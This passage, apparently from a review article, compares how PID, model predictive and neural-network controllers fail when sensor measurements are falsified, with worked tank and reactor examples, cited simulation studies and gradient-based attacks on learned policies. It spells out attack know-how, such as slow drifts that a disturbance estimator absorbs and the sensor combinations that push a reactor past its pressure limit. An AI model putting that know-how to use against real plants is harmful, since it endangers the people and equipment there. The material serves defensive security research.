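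They also simulated a loss of signal, in which the controller keeps using the last value it received. In 20 runs, each with a 20-hour loss, the pressure never exceeded 2,900 kilopascals. This fits the tank example, where a measurement frozen at the set point does no harm while conditions are steady.

Huang, Cárdenas and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding the physical and economic consequences of attacks on control systems*, studied the same reactor and found why the pressure sensor matters so much. They forced the purge valve shut but left all the measurements true. The pressure rose only to 2,900 kilopascals, because the controller also uses the pressure measurement to set the main feed, and it cut the feed. A false pressure reading of zero shuts the purge valve and also keeps the controller from cutting the feed, so it did more harm than forcing the valve shut.

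They then froze the pressure measurement and halved the production measurement at the same time, though each falsification had been harmless alone. The production loop opened the feed to make up the apparent shortfall, while the pressure loops could not detect the rising pressure. The reactor passed 3,000 kilopascals fairly quickly. In another test, a false production reading of zero didn't make the reactor unsafe but made it more expensive to run, because the extra feed raised the pressure and the purge valve vented more of the reactants.

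Cárdenas and colleagues call the plant very resilient and attribute this to its expert design, in which no single PI loop receives every measurement or moves every actuator. They also tested a residual detector that, after an alarm, replaced the suspect measurement with a model's estimate. This kept the reactor safe when the pressure measurement was halved. At the chosen detection thresholds, falsifications too small to trigger an alarm did not make the reactor unsafe.

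The long delay before the reactor became unsafe, however, comes from this simplified plant, not from PI control. In *Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge*, Esquivel-Vargas, Castellanos and colleagues (2022) used the full Tennessee Eastman model with two conventional control schemes. They held the reading of one sensor at a time at an arbitrary constant for up to 72 hours. Under the first scheme, falsifying 15 of the 16 sensors caused a shutdown, the fastest in about six minutes. Under the second, 7 of 10 did, the fastest in about nine minutes. When they instead used the lowest or highest value previously recorded by each sensor, the fastest shutdowns took between 34 and 47 minutes on average. These times run until the plant breaks any of its operating limits, whereas the 20 hours covers only the time to an unsafe pressure.

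The effect of falsifying a given sensor could also depend heavily on the control scheme. Replacing one sensor's reading with the same false constant shut down the plant after more than eight hours under the first scheme, but in less than nine minutes under the second. For another sensor, the first scheme failed sooner, in 6 minutes compared with 26. A comparison between a neural policy and "classical control" could therefore favor either one, depending on which classical scheme and sensor the researchers chose.

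### Are PID responses interpretable and bounded?

A common argument for PID over neural networks is that PID's responses are interpretable and bounded. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues attribute PID's popularity partly to its simplicity and robustness. They also quote critics who find machine-learning models hard to interpret, but those critics were writing about energy prediction, not control.

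The claim that PID is interpretable is justified for a single loop. Every tank figure in this section follows from a short formula, and an engineer can use the same formulas to work out how long operators have to react, or how high to mount an independent switch that shuts the valve. A trained network has no comparably short formulas for this. But the formulas only predict the overflow; they don't prevent it. The advantage also shrinks with several loops. Each PI formula in the reactor is simple, but it took simulations to show that a false pressure measurement is more dangerous than a closed purge valve.

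"Bounded" can mean two things. The first is that the valve cannot open beyond 100%. That limit applies equally to a neural policy controlling the same valve, and a fully open valve is enough to flood the tank.

The second is that a small change in the measurement causes only a small immediate change in the command. PID does have an advantage over an unconstrained policy here, because its proportional and filtered derivative terms have fixed maximum gains. The integral term has no such bound over time, so even a tiny persistent error can eventually open the valve fully, as the one-centimetre example showed.

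Two conventional controllers that behave identically in normal operation can differ in how far an attacker who falsifies measurements can push the plant. In *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, Huisman, Lefeber and colleagues (2025) restructure a given controller so that its normal behaviour stays the same but its response to disturbances and falsified sensor readings changes. They then choose the version that keeps the plant within the smallest possible range of states under disturbances of limited size, and demonstrate it on a process with four connected tanks.

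## How does model predictive control fail when its measurements are false?

An MPC has no integral term, but many MPCs remove steady errors by estimating an unmeasured disturbance. A false measurement can make that estimate grow, much as the integral term in a PID controller winds up. The MPC's limits may not protect the process either, because they apply only to the estimated state.

### The frozen level measurement under MPC

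An MPC now controls the valve on the two-square-metre tank from the PI example. The water is at two metres, the valve is half open and demand is 10 litres a second. An attacker again freezes the measurement at 1.8 metres. The MPC runs once a minute, keeps the predicted level below 2.8 metres and has no penalty for moving the valve.

As in the earlier MPC example, the estimator moves its level estimate 40% of the way from the prediction towards the measurement. At each run it also raises its estimate of the demand by 4 litres a second for each metre by which the measurement falls below the prediction. The MPC then chooses the opening that should bring the estimated level to two metres within a minute.

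In the first run, the measurement is 20 centimetres below the prediction, so the level estimate becomes 1.92 metres and the demand estimate becomes 10.8 litres a second. Raising the level by 8 centimetres in a minute takes 2.7 litres a second more than the demand, so the valve opens to 67%. The model predicts 2.00 metres for the next run, but the measurement is still 1.80 metres, so the demand estimate rises by another 0.8 litres a second and the valve opens further.

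| Time since the freeze | Estimated demand | Valve opening | Predicted level a minute later | True level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 10.8 l/s | 67% | 2.00 m | 2.00 m |
| 2 min | 12.4 l/s | 75% | 2.00 m | 2.23 m |
| 4 min | 14.0 l/s | 83% | 2.00 m | 2.56 m |
| 6 min | 15.6 l/s | 91% | 2.00 m | 2.98 m |

The water passes the 2.8-metre limit after a little over five minutes and overflows after six. The limit has no effect because none of the MPC's plans contains a level above 2.00 metres. An operator looking at the MPC's figures would see a safe level and a rising demand.

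The PI loop overflowed after 290 seconds, but the difference depends on tuning. The tank would overflow sooner with an estimator that corrected its demand figure more strongly. The false demand also affects the whole plan, not just the next minute, because the estimated disturbance is usually assumed to stay constant over the prediction horizon (*Hierarchical 2-degree-of-freedom control combining Youla-Kucera parameterization and model predictive control*, 2026).

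The MPC recovers faster than a PI loop without anti-windup. If the attack lasts an hour, the demand estimate levels off near 20 litres a second, because a steady level with a fully open valve implies an outflow of 20. When the true measurement of 3.0 metres returns, the valve closes to 29% at the next run and the overflow stops. The PI loop without anti-windup kept the tank overflowing for almost nine minutes. The MPC has this advantage only if its estimator uses the valve's real opening rather than a command beyond the valve's limits.

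### How the disturbance estimate absorbs a bias

The standard way to remove steady errors from MPC, as *Model-plant mismatch learning offset-free model predictive control* (2020) sets it out, is to add a constant disturbance d to the plant model:

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) + Bd·d(k)

d(k+1) = d(k)

y(k) = C·x(k) + Cd·d(k)

Here x is the state, u the command and y the measurement. The matrix Bd lets the disturbance act on the process, as an unmeasured demand does, while Cd adds it directly to the output. *A Novel Approach to Disturbance Rejection in Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2021) notes that many industrial MPC packages add the disturbance to the output, and that designers choose these matrices without considering the actual disturbance.

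Suppose the model of a heated vessel predicts a temperature 50 degrees above the surroundings, but the sensor reads 55. If the difference is modelled as an output disturbance d, the estimator eventually sets d to 5. The MPC then targets a modelled temperature of 45 degrees to bring the measurement to 50. This correction is right if the heater is stronger than modelled, but if the sensor reads 5 degrees too high, it leaves the vessel 5 degrees too cold. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) uses this structure. The prediction error corrects the estimates of both state and disturbance, and the disturbance estimate then determines the steady state that the controller targets.

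A steady bias also disappears from the residual. The estimator updates the disturbance by

d(k+1) = d(k) + L · residual,

where L is a matrix of gains. Once the loop has settled, d no longer changes, so L times the residual must be zero. If there are as many disturbances as measurements and L is invertible, the residual itself is zero. Anyone watching the residual therefore has only the settling period in which to notice a constant bias.

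It might seem better to have the estimator work out the sensor's bias and subtract it. For the tank, that is mathematically impossible from the level measurement alone. The state and the disturbance can both be estimated only if the model without the disturbance passes that test by itself and

rank [ A − I, Bd ; C, Cd ] = number of states + number of disturbances.

The tank has one state and one disturbance, so the rank must be 2. A and C are both 1. If the disturbance is a sensor offset, Bd is 0 and Cd is 1, so the rows are (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the rank is 1. If it is an unmeasured demand, the rows are (0, −0.03) and (1, 0) and the rank is 2. The estimator can therefore estimate a demand but not an offset. *Offset-Free Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2026) states the general restriction that a constant output disturbance cannot be distinguished from a plant's own integrating modes.

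An attacker can exploit this most easily with a slow drift. If the measurement sinks by a centimetre a minute relative to the true level, as in the earlier drift example, the residual peaks at 1.6 centimetres. It fades within about a quarter of an hour, as the estimator treats the drift as extra demand. The true level passes 2.8 metres after about 80 minutes.

### Limits that hold only for the estimate

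A limit matters most when the plant runs close to it. Suppose the operators raise the tank's set point to 2.7 metres to store water before a busy period, and the sensor reads 20 centimetres too low. The MPC settles at an estimated level of 2.7 metres, which is within its 2.8-metre limit, but the water is actually at 2.9 metres. A PI loop would take the water to the same height, but operators wouldn't rely on it to enforce the limit.

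Chamanbaz, Dabbene and Bouffanais (2019), in *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems*, simulated an attack on an MPC that controls the water levels in two tanks. A pump fills the first tank, which drains into the second, and the MPC keeps both levels below a hard limit of 1. An attacker who subtracted a positive value from the first tank's level reading made both tanks overflow.

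Repeating the same false measurements can do more damage in a chemical reactor. Durand (2019), in *Process/Equipment Design Implications for Control System Cybersecurity*, simulated an MPC that adjusts the feed concentration and heating of a stirred reactor every 36 seconds. For an hour, the controller received the same false state: a concentration of 0.05 kilomoles per cubic metre and a temperature of 440 kelvin. The outlet temperature rose to 320 kelvin above normal. With a false temperature of 430 kelvin, the outlet temperature rose to 547 kelvin above normal.

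An MPC without memory computes the same first move whenever it starts from the same state, so the reactor ran on a fixed feed and a fixed heating rate, as if nobody were controlling it. The worst falsification is also hard to guess, since changing the false temperature by 10 kelvin between the two runs raised the true temperature by more than 200 kelvin.

Durand used the example to argue that control design alone cannot prevent such attacks. In the first run, the reactor vessel would have survived, but a pipe with an unusually stiff joint would have deformed permanently. A more flexible joint protected the pipe, but the second run then exceeded what the vessel could withstand. To illustrate this, Durand made some unrealistic assumptions about the equipment, so the temperatures are a poor guide to real reactors. Control design alone does suffice for some plants, such as one that settles safely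 under a constant input, because the controller can ignore the sensors.

False measurements can make MPC fail without looking extreme. In *Control System Cyberattack Detection using Lyapunov-Based Economic Model Predictive Control* (2020), Oyama and Durand gave a reactor's MPC a constant false concentration and temperature from inside the reactor's stability region, the set of states from which the controller can provably keep the reactor under control. The true state left the region, but checking that the measurements stayed inside it would not have detected the problem.

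### When the solver finds no plan

False data can also stop the optimisation from producing any answer. Suppose the attacker freezes the tank's level measurement at 3.0 metres when the true level is 1.8, and the 2.8-metre ceiling is strict. The MPC shuts the valve at once. The model predicts a falling level, but the measurement doesn't fall, so the estimator keeps lowering its estimate of demand.

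After three minutes the estimated level is 2.79 metres and the estimated demand is slightly negative, as if water were flowing back into the tank. The model now predicts a level above 2.8 metres a minute later even with the valve shut, so no plan satisfies the limits. The true level is 1.1 metres and falling by 30 centimetres a minute.

What happens next depends on the fallback:

- If the MPC repeats its last move, the valve stays shut and the tank runs dry in less than four minutes.
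- If the solver may exceed the ceiling at a high penalty, it still finds a plan, but the best one keeps the valve shut, with the same result.
- A backup PI loop that uses the same sensor keeps the valve shut too.
- A fixed half-open valve holds the water at 1.1 metres as long as the demand stays at 10 litres a second.

Only the fixed opening helps, because it doesn't use the false measurement. But it would also fail on a plant that is unstable without feedback.

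Some MPC designs treat infeasibility as a warning. Chamanbaz and colleagues describe one by Rosich, Voos and colleagues (2013), which declares an attack if no sequence of commands can keep the plant within its safe limits over the prediction horizon. An ordinary PI loop gives no such warning, and neither does a network trained to imitate an MPC, unless the designer adds a separate check. But in the tank example the warning comes late, and false readings that make a dangerous level look normal never trigger it.

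Oyama and Durand's longer paper, *Integrated Cyberattack Detection and Resilient Control Strategies* (2020), proves that its MPC has a feasible solution whenever the estimated state lies in the stability region. When the estimate leaves that region, one of the paper's designs shuts the plant down. The shutdown protects the equipment, but it also lets anyone who can write an implausible value stop production.

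### What a model can catch

The frozen measurement in the first tank example is easy to spot with a model, because the MPC predicts 2.00 metres and receives 1.80 seven times in a row. Engineers can add the same check to PI loops, as Cárdenas and colleagues did.

Chamanbaz and colleagues built this comparison into their controller. The controller saves each prediction for the end of its planning horizon as a reference, and later plans must stay within 0.01 of that reference at the predicted time. When that time comes, the detector compares the measurement with the reference and adds any part of the difference above 0.01 to a running total. It raises an alarm when the total passes 0.1. In simulation, the detector caught the attack that had flooded both tanks, with and without sensor noise.

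If the permitted deviation from earlier predictions is too small, the MPC cannot respond well to new conditions, and if it is too large, attacks get through. The design also assumes that the attacker never alters measurements and commands at the same time. The model in this example has no disturbance estimate, so the controller cannot treat a false reading as an unexpected demand. Adding one would remove steady errors from the control but make slow falsification harder to detect.

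Redundant estimates give a stronger guarantee. In one of Oyama and Durand's designs, several estimators use different sensors, and a difference between their estimates above a threshold triggers an alarm and shuts down the plant. The true state provably stays within bounds until the alarm if at least one estimator receives only true measurements and noise and disturbances are small enough. In a reactor simulation, Oyama and Durand compared the measured state with an estimate based on temperature alone. At the next sample, the detector flagged a false increase of 0.1 kilomoles per cubic metre in the measured concentration. It missed an increase of 0.01, but the reactor stayed within its stability region for the rest of the simulated hour.

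They also switched the MPC briefly to randomly chosen operating points to check whether the measurements moved towards each new point as the theory predicts. This exposed the constant false state described above, but it would not necessarily expose an attacker who sent a plausible moving sequence.

MPC also makes it easy to limit how fast an actuator moves. If the tank's valve can move by at most two percentage points a minute, the freeze at 1.8 metres takes about 12 minutes to cause an overflow instead of six. But the valve is then 76% open, and once the true measurement returns, it takes 13 minutes to close to 50%, with the tank overflowing throughout. The limit would also slow the response to a real change in demand. Engineers can put the same limit on a PID loop, so it alone isn't a reason to prefer MPC.

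### Heat-pump wear and valve wear in a simulated building

The tank examples don't establish which controller is affected more in practice. *Vulnerability of Building Energy Management against Targeted False Data Injection Attacks* (Ge, Norouzi and colleagues, 2023) compared the two directly by simulating a five-room commercial building in winter, with underfloor heating supplied by a heat pump.

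Their MPC uses a nonlinear model of room, floor and wall temperatures. It chooses the supply water temperature, the supply air temperature and each room's valve position, within limits on their values and rates of change. The baseline, which they call a rule-based PI controller, switches the supply water or air between two temperature levels when a room leaves its comfort range. If the error remains large, it adjusts that room's valve.

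The attacker adds an error of up to 5 degrees in either direction to one room's temperature measurement. An optimiser chooses the error to maximise a formula for the heat pump's power use, in order to wear the pump out. Ge and colleagues found the sensor in the south room the most damaging and reported results only for that one. Their figures cover three of the five rooms:

| | PI, no attack | PI, attacked | MPC, no attack | MPC, attacked |
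|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared temperature error, centre | 5.37 | 5.82 | 1.51 | 2.38 |
| Mean squared temperature error, south | 5.06 | 6.09 | 1.68 | 4.28 |
| Mean squared temperature error, west | 5.00 | 6.09 | 1.68 | 4.59 |
| Energy over three months, three rooms together | 3,099 kWh | 3,089 kWh | 3,297 kWh | 4,067 kWh |
| Estimated heat-pump life | 15 years | 15 years | 15 years | 13.21 years |
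| Valve operations, centre | 33 | 980 | 16 | 15 |
| Valve operations, south | 218 | 144 | 85 | 82 |
| Valve operations, west | 216 | 220 | 61 | 95 |

The attack raised energy use in these rooms by 23% and cut the heat pump's estimated life by 12% under MPC, but neither changed noticeably under PI. However, the PI controller operated the centre room's valve almost thirty times as often, even though the false measurement came from the south room. Across the three rooms, valve operations nearly tripled under PI and rose by less than a fifth under MPC.

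Whether MPC was more vulnerable depends on the measure. The attack increased its temperature errors more than the PI controller's, both in absolute terms and relative to normal operation. Even so, the attacked MPC tracked better in every room than the PI controller did without an attack. An owner who cares about comfort would choose MPC with or without an attacker, though one who worries about replacing the heat pump might not.

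The PI controller may seem resistant partly because it tracks poorly. A mean squared error of 5 corresponds to a typical error of more than two degrees, so the caution about the static law on the heated vessel applies here too. Because the PI controller switches between two supply temperatures, it may also be less able to drive the heat pump harder. A well-tuned continuous PI loop could have behaved quite differently. The MPC could change a valve only once every five minutes, and Ge and colleagues credit this restriction with protecting the valves. A similar restriction might have protected the PI controller's valves too.

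The attack had only one goal, and an attack meant to wear out valves or make rooms uncomfortable might have reversed the ranking. The optimisation includes the building's dynamics but not the controller's reaction to the false measurement, so it may not have found the worst attack on either controller. The 13.21 years is extrapolated from three months of estimated power use, not taken from an observed failure. The west room's energy use is listed as 1,312.73 kWh both under the attacked PI controller and under the MPC without an attack, which may be a copying error. If so, the true increase under MPC could be larger or smaller.

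### Resilient MPC with stored moves

A resilient MPC can keep the planned moves that an ordinary MPC discards and use them when the measurement becomes suspect. *Stochastic Tube-based Model Predictive Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Xiao, Chai and colleagues, 2025) combines this idea with a detector and tube-based MPC.

Tube-based MPC plans with a model that has no disturbances and uses feedback to keep the real plant within a fixed margin of the plan. The planned path and the margin around it form the tube. The designer tightens the plan's limits by that margin. For example, if disturbances and small falsifications can move the tank's level up to 10 centimetres from the plan, the plan must stay below 2.7 metres to keep the water below 2.8 metres.

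For larger falsifications, the scheme works as follows:

1. After each trusted measurement, it stores the next few planned moves and predicted states.
2. It compares each new measurement with the stored prediction for that moment.
3. If the difference is below a threshold, it computes and stores a new plan.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, it ignores the measurement and applies the next stored move.
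5. If the stored moves run out, it uses the current measurement, even if that still looks false.

Xiao and colleagues prove that the plant's deviation stays bounded under this scheme. They assume a linear model, limited disturbances and a starting state from which a feasible plan exists even if the longest expected run of attacks comes first. They also assume that attacks occur at random, independently and with a fixed probability.

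That last assumption determines how many moves to store. In their main simulation, each measurement has a 20% chance of being false, and the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. About 17% of measurements are false by more than the threshold. The chance of five such measurements in a row within 100 steps is about 1%, so they treat it as impossible and store five moves. But the simulated controller runs ten times a second, so 100 steps take ten seconds. Over an hour, the same rates would produce about four runs of five or more.

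A deliberate attacker has no reason to falsify measurements at random. Suppose a simplified version of the scheme controls the two-square-metre tank, with a known demand of 10 litres a second, a detection threshold of 10 centimetres and a level measurement frozen at 1.8 metres. For five minutes the stored moves keep the valve half open and the level steady. In the sixth minute the controller has to accept the false measurement, and the water rises by 20 centimetres. The controller then rejects the measurement for another five minutes, and the cycle repeats. The tank overflows after 30 minutes, compared with five for the same MPC without a detector, so the detector provides a useful delay but doesn't stabilise the level.

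The scheme performs well against the random attacks it was designed for. Xiao and colleagues tested it on a simulated mass attached to a spring, using a penalty that combined deviation from the target and control effort. Over 100 runs, the average penalty was 1.19, compared with 7.54 for ordinary tube-based MPC and 1.66 for an earlier resilient design. When they raised the limit on ordinary disturbances from 0.05 to 2, the reduction in the penalty relative to ordinary tube-based MPC fell from 79% to 12%.

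The results also depended on the threshold, which worked best between 2 and 6. A threshold of 14 let through enough false measurements to raise the cost to 39% above that of an MPC without attacks, and at 0.5, false alarms helped to raise it by 11%. In a simulated building whose controller had to follow a varying power target, the scheme cut the typical error from 15.3 under standard MPC to 8.8. None of the tests included a PID loop or a learned controller.

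## What can go wrong in a neural policy that cannot go wrong in a PID loop?

A PID controller turns one measurement into a command using three fixed settings. A neural policy may combine thirty measurements using tens of thousands of parameters that no engineer chose. An attacker can therefore introduce small errors in many sensors so that their effects add up, or feed the policy a combination of readings on which nobody has tested it.

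Part of this weakness comes from having many inputs rather than from the neural network, so a linear controller that reads thirty sensors shares some of it.

### Small errors that add up

Let y be the list of measurements and π the policy, so that the command is u = π(y). If an attacker changes the measurements by small amounts Δy, the command changes by approximately

Δu ≈ J · Δy.

J is the policy's Jacobian, a table of slopes giving the change in each command per unit change in each measurement. For one command and n measurements, it is a single row, J₁ to Jₙ.

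Research on these attacks usually allows each measurement to move by up to a fixed amount ε. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) uses this attack budget for continuous measurements, and also requires the false values to be ones the system could produce. The command changes most when every measurement moves by the full ε, up where its slope is positive and down where it is negative:

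largest |Δu| ≈ ε · (|J₁| + |J₂| + … + |Jₙ|).

This is a gradient-guided perturbation. In practice, attackers often follow the gradient of a loss L, such as the difference between the policy's new command and its original one. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard one-step formula:

y* = y + ε · sign(∇L(y)).

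The iterated version takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, because the slopes of a network change along the way.

A linear controller also has a worst direction, in which all the input shifts push the output the same way. Suppose it multiplies each of 30 inputs by 0.1 and adds the results, and an attacker can shift each input by 0.02. Each shift moves the output by 0.002, so together they can move it by 0.06, or six percentage points if the output is a valve opening between 0 and 1. Shifts of the same size in random directions mostly cancel and typically move the output by about 0.011 (0.002 times the square root of 30). An attacker who controls only three sensors can move it by 0.006.

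A PID loop reads one measurement, so a false reading can only be too high or too low. A plant run by PID loops may have as many sensors as one run by a neural policy, but they are divided among many controllers. Cárdenas and colleagues credited this arrangement for the resilience of their simulated reactor. If one policy reads every sensor and moves every valve, a single false reading can affect all the valves at once. The same is true of an MPC that controls the whole plant.

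### Slopes that change from place to place

An engineer can calculate the linear controller's figure of 0.06 once and rely on it everywhere, but a neural network's slopes depend on its inputs.

Many networks are built from units that output zero until a weighted sum of their inputs passes a threshold and then rise in a straight line. Here is a tank policy with one such unit, where e is the measured error in metres and u the valve opening in percent:

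u = 50 + 100·e + 1,500·max(0, e − 0.25).

If the error never exceeds 25 centimetres during training, the last term is always zero and the policy behaves exactly like a proportional controller. The 1,500 then has no effect on the penalty, so minimising the penalty does not require changing it. But if a false measurement falls from 1.75 to 1.74 metres, the valve opening jumps from 75% to 91%, whereas a one-centimetre change within the training range would move it by only one percentage point.

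A real policy is much harder to inspect than that formula, whose fault anyone can find by reading it. In *The ART of CityLearn* (Broda-Milian, 2024), a thesis on attacks against a battery controller, the example network has 31 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and 10 outputs, for a total of more than 75,000 adjustable numbers. Engineers sometimes give a PID controller different gains for different operating conditions, but they choose those gains themselves and can print them in a table.

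According to *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), deep networks are sensitive to small input changes because they depend on local gradients and their nonlinear layers amplify the changes. The survey also lists the two weaknesses that Lawrence and colleagues warned of: poor performance outside the training data and opaque decisions.

### Readings that never occurred together in training

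A falsified measurement can look normal on its own and still contradict the other sensors. Training may do almost nothing to determine how the policy responds to such a contradiction.

For example, the tank might have two level sensors, y₁ and y₂, and a linear policy that learns the weights a and b in

u = 50 + a·(r − y₁) + b·(r − y₂).

In a simulator without sensor noise, the two readings are always equal, so only the sum of their weights, a + b, affects the valve. If the best sum is 100, weights of 50 and 50 work just as well as weights of 1,000 and −900. But if an attacker makes the first sensor read one centimetre too low, the policy with equal weights opens the valve by half a point, and the other opens it by 10 points.

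With plain gradient descent, the policy that results depends on the random starting weights. Because the two inputs are identical, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. Adding independent noise to the simulated sensors helps, because the valve would then jitter about 19 times as much under the second policy as under the first, and training would penalise the jitter.

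This ambiguity affects any controller fitted to data, including a linear one. It doesn't arise in a PID loop, which has only one measurement, and an engineer designing a two-sensor controller by hand would choose the weights deliberately. Few plants feed a controller exact duplicates, but many measurements normally move together (such as the temperatures at neighbouring points in a column, or a valve's position and the flow through it), and falsifying one breaks the pattern.

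Large falsifications cause a simpler problem because they can push a reading outside the range the network was trained on. If the level reading drops to zero, a PID controller's response still follows from its formula, even if that response is undesirable. A network trained on levels between 1.8 and 2.2 metres will also produce a command, but its training does not ensure that the command is sensible.

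### Memory

Some policies use past measurements as well as the present one, most simply by taking in a fixed window of recent readings. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019), an early attempt to prove limits on what such attacks can do, points out that the past readings can then be treated as extra inputs. Thirty sensors with ten readings each make 300 inputs, and an attacker who persists for ten steps can shift all of them. If the policy averages the ten readings, the worst case for the linear example stays at 0.06. If it responds to differences between them, as a derivative term does, the worst case can be much larger.

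With a fixed window, a false reading disappears from memory after ten steps. Recurrent policies carry an internal state forward indefinitely, and that state can get stuck. Consider a single unit with the rule

z(k+1) = tanh(2·z(k) + x(k)),

where x is a signal computed from the measurements and is normally zero. The function tanh flattens out at −1 and 1. Left alone, the unit settles at either −0.96 or +0.96. If it is at −0.96 and one false reading makes x equal to 3 for a single step, z jumps to +0.80 and then climbs to +0.96, where it remains after x has returned to zero. A policy that had learned to use this unit to tell start-up from normal operation would then be in the wrong mode, with true measurements.

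The effect of a false measurement also persists in a PI controller, through its integral term. But once true measurements return, the resulting error corrects the integral, as long as the loop is stable. True measurements may also correct the recurrent unit's state, but only if training happened to give them that effect.

A policy with no memory avoids windup. Given the frozen level measurement from the PI example, a memoryless policy with the same proportional response would open the valve once and leave it there. The tank would still overflow, but later, and the valve would close as soon as the true measurement returned. However, such a policy leaves the standing error that the integral term normally removes.

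### Outputs that flatten at their limits

Designers often end a policy with a function that keeps the command within the actuator's range, for example u = 50 + 50·tanh(z), where z is the network's raw output. When z is 0, the valve is half open, and a change of 0.1 in z moves it by about 5 percentage points. When z is 3, the valve is 99.8% open, and the same change moves it by about 0.05 points.

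A policy that keeps its valve near a limit is insensitive to small measurement errors, as is a PID controller whose command is beyond the valve's range. But this insensitivity can mislead a tester who uses gradients to search for harmful inputs. A near-zero gradient gives the search little guidance, so it may stop before finding a larger change in the inputs that would close the valve halfway, and the policy then looks robust. Rounding the command to a few fixed steps has a similar effect, because the gradient is then zero except at the jumps between steps.

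### Networks that imitate an MPC

If a network reproduces an MPC closely everywhere, it can hardly be more vulnerable than the MPC. Let κ(x) be the MPC's command for the estimated state x, and suppose the network's command π(x) never differs from it by more than δ. If a falsified measurement moves the estimate by Δx, then

|π(x + Δx) − π(x)| ≤ |κ(x + Δx) − κ(x)| + 2δ.

If δ is one point of valve opening, the network adds at most two points to the change that the MPC would have made. The network is also affected by weaknesses in the estimator, which it normally shares with the MPC.

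The inequality holds even if the network's slopes are wrong. A ripple with an amplitude of one point that repeated every millimetre of water level would reach a slope of more than 6,000 points per metre, but it could never move the valve by more than two points. A large Jacobian therefore matters only if the steep stretch is long enough to change the command substantially. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) trains the network to match the MPC's first derivative as well as its output, which should improve the fit between the training points.

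Making δ small everywhere is hard. *Efficient representation and approximation of model predictive control laws via deep learning* (2018) describes the usual training, which minimises the mean squared difference between the two controllers' commands over randomly chosen states. This average can be small even when the error at one state is dangerously large. If the network is off by 0.1 points at 9,999 states and by 40 points at one, the root mean square error is only 0.4 points, and an attacker may be able to steer the estimate to that state.

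Alsmeier and colleagues use the network's accuracy at the training points to bound its error across the whole training region. The bound holds only if the points cover the region well and neither the MPC's command nor the network's changes too abruptly between them. Outside the region, the network extrapolates without a bound, whereas an MPC that receives an unfamiliar state at least solves a new optimisation problem that includes the actuator's limits.

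### A battery controller in CityLearn

A network's sensitivity matters much more in some networks than in others. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) tested this in CityLearn, a simulator based on recorded data from Californian homes. The policies controlled one building's battery. Every hour they received 31 inputs, such as weather, prices and the battery's charge, and set how much to charge or discharge. The main score is the building's electricity consumption divided by its consumption without a smart controller, so lower is better.

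The first policy, trained with a common reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO, chose among 20 fixed charging and discharging levels. Without an attack it scored 0.88, where lower is better. Two gradient-guided attacks that tried only to change its decisions succeeded at about 99% of the time steps, but raised the score to just 0.91 and 0.93. Most of the changed decisions were nearly as good as the originals, since charging slightly more than planned does little harm.

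A third attack steered the policy towards the most wasteful decision each hour and raised the score to 3.27. It needed changes about ten times as large, including temperature readings that were wrong by several degrees, which anyone plotting the data would have noticed.

Broda-Milian and colleagues then designed an attack to turn charging into discharging and vice versa. They tested it on the PPO policy and on a SAC policy, which was trained by a different algorithm and can output any charging rate. The attack shifted each input, scaled to run from 0 to 1, by up to 0.05. It reversed 96% of the SAC policy's decisions and raised that policy's score to 1.24. It reversed 26% of the PPO policy's decisions and raised the score to 0.96, which is still better than having no controller.

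For a subtler version, they cut the limit to 0.03 or less, left the time and solar generation inputs alone and kept every false value within its normal range. That last restriction alone reduced the damage by more than a third, so a simple range check on the inputs is worth having. They also trained a third policy, using PPO with continuous outputs. The table gives the increase in each score, again relative to a building without a smart controller:

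| Increase caused by the attack | PPO, fixed levels | PPO, continuous | SAC, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity consumption | 0.025 | 0.104 | 0.085 |
| Daily peaks | 0.060 | 0.093 | 0.273 |
| Hour-to-hour swings | 0.142 | 0.156 | 0.123 |

The same attack did about four times as much damage, measured by electricity consumption, to the continuous PPO policy as to the one with fixed output levels. Using fixed levels had almost no effect on performance without an attack. Broda-Milian concludes that continuous outputs are less robust whichever algorithm trains them, but that is a broad claim to base on three policies and one building. The continuous PPO policy also needed 80 times as many training episodes and a different reward to reach a similar score, so the two policies differ in more than their outputs. The policy with fixed levels did worse than SAC when damage was measured by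 hour-to-hour swings.

The attacks above require a copy of the policy. Broda-Milian and colleagues also tried one that needs only a record of the policy's past inputs and decisions. The attacker trains an imitation of the policy on that record and follows the imitation's gradient. This attack had to shift the inputs by about 0.13 to cancel the controller's entire benefit for the policy with fixed levels, and by 0.05 to 0.06 for the other two. Random noise did no significant damage even at 0.2.

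The experiments show large differences in vulnerability between neural policies that perform about equally well in normal operation. They didn't include a PID loop, an MPC or a simple charging schedule, so they don't show whether any of these policies is more vulnerable than a conventional controller. Falsified weather or price readings couldn't mislead a schedule based only on the clock, because it doesn't use them.

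### Simulated robots

Most other evidence comes from games and robotics simulators. According to *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library and benchmark for this research, Huang and colleagues were the first to demonstrate the weakness systematically, in policies trained with three algorithms. Their 2017 experiments used Atari games. Later work covered continuous control. *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms* (Liu, Lee and Sarkar, 2024) compared five training algorithms on five simulated robots, because earlier studies had rarely tested several algorithms under the same attacks.

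Zhang and colleagues provide more recent figures from two simulated four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal. Each policy reads 34 values, including joint angles and body speed, and sends 12 commands to the legs a hundred times a second. The reward increases with forward speed and decreases with the effort of the motors. Averaged over 20 runs of up to four seconds, the loss of reward was:

| Perturbation | Aliengo (budget 0.025) | ANYmal (budget 0.1) |
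|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| One gradient step | 13% | 21% |
| Strongest attack | 34% | 45% |

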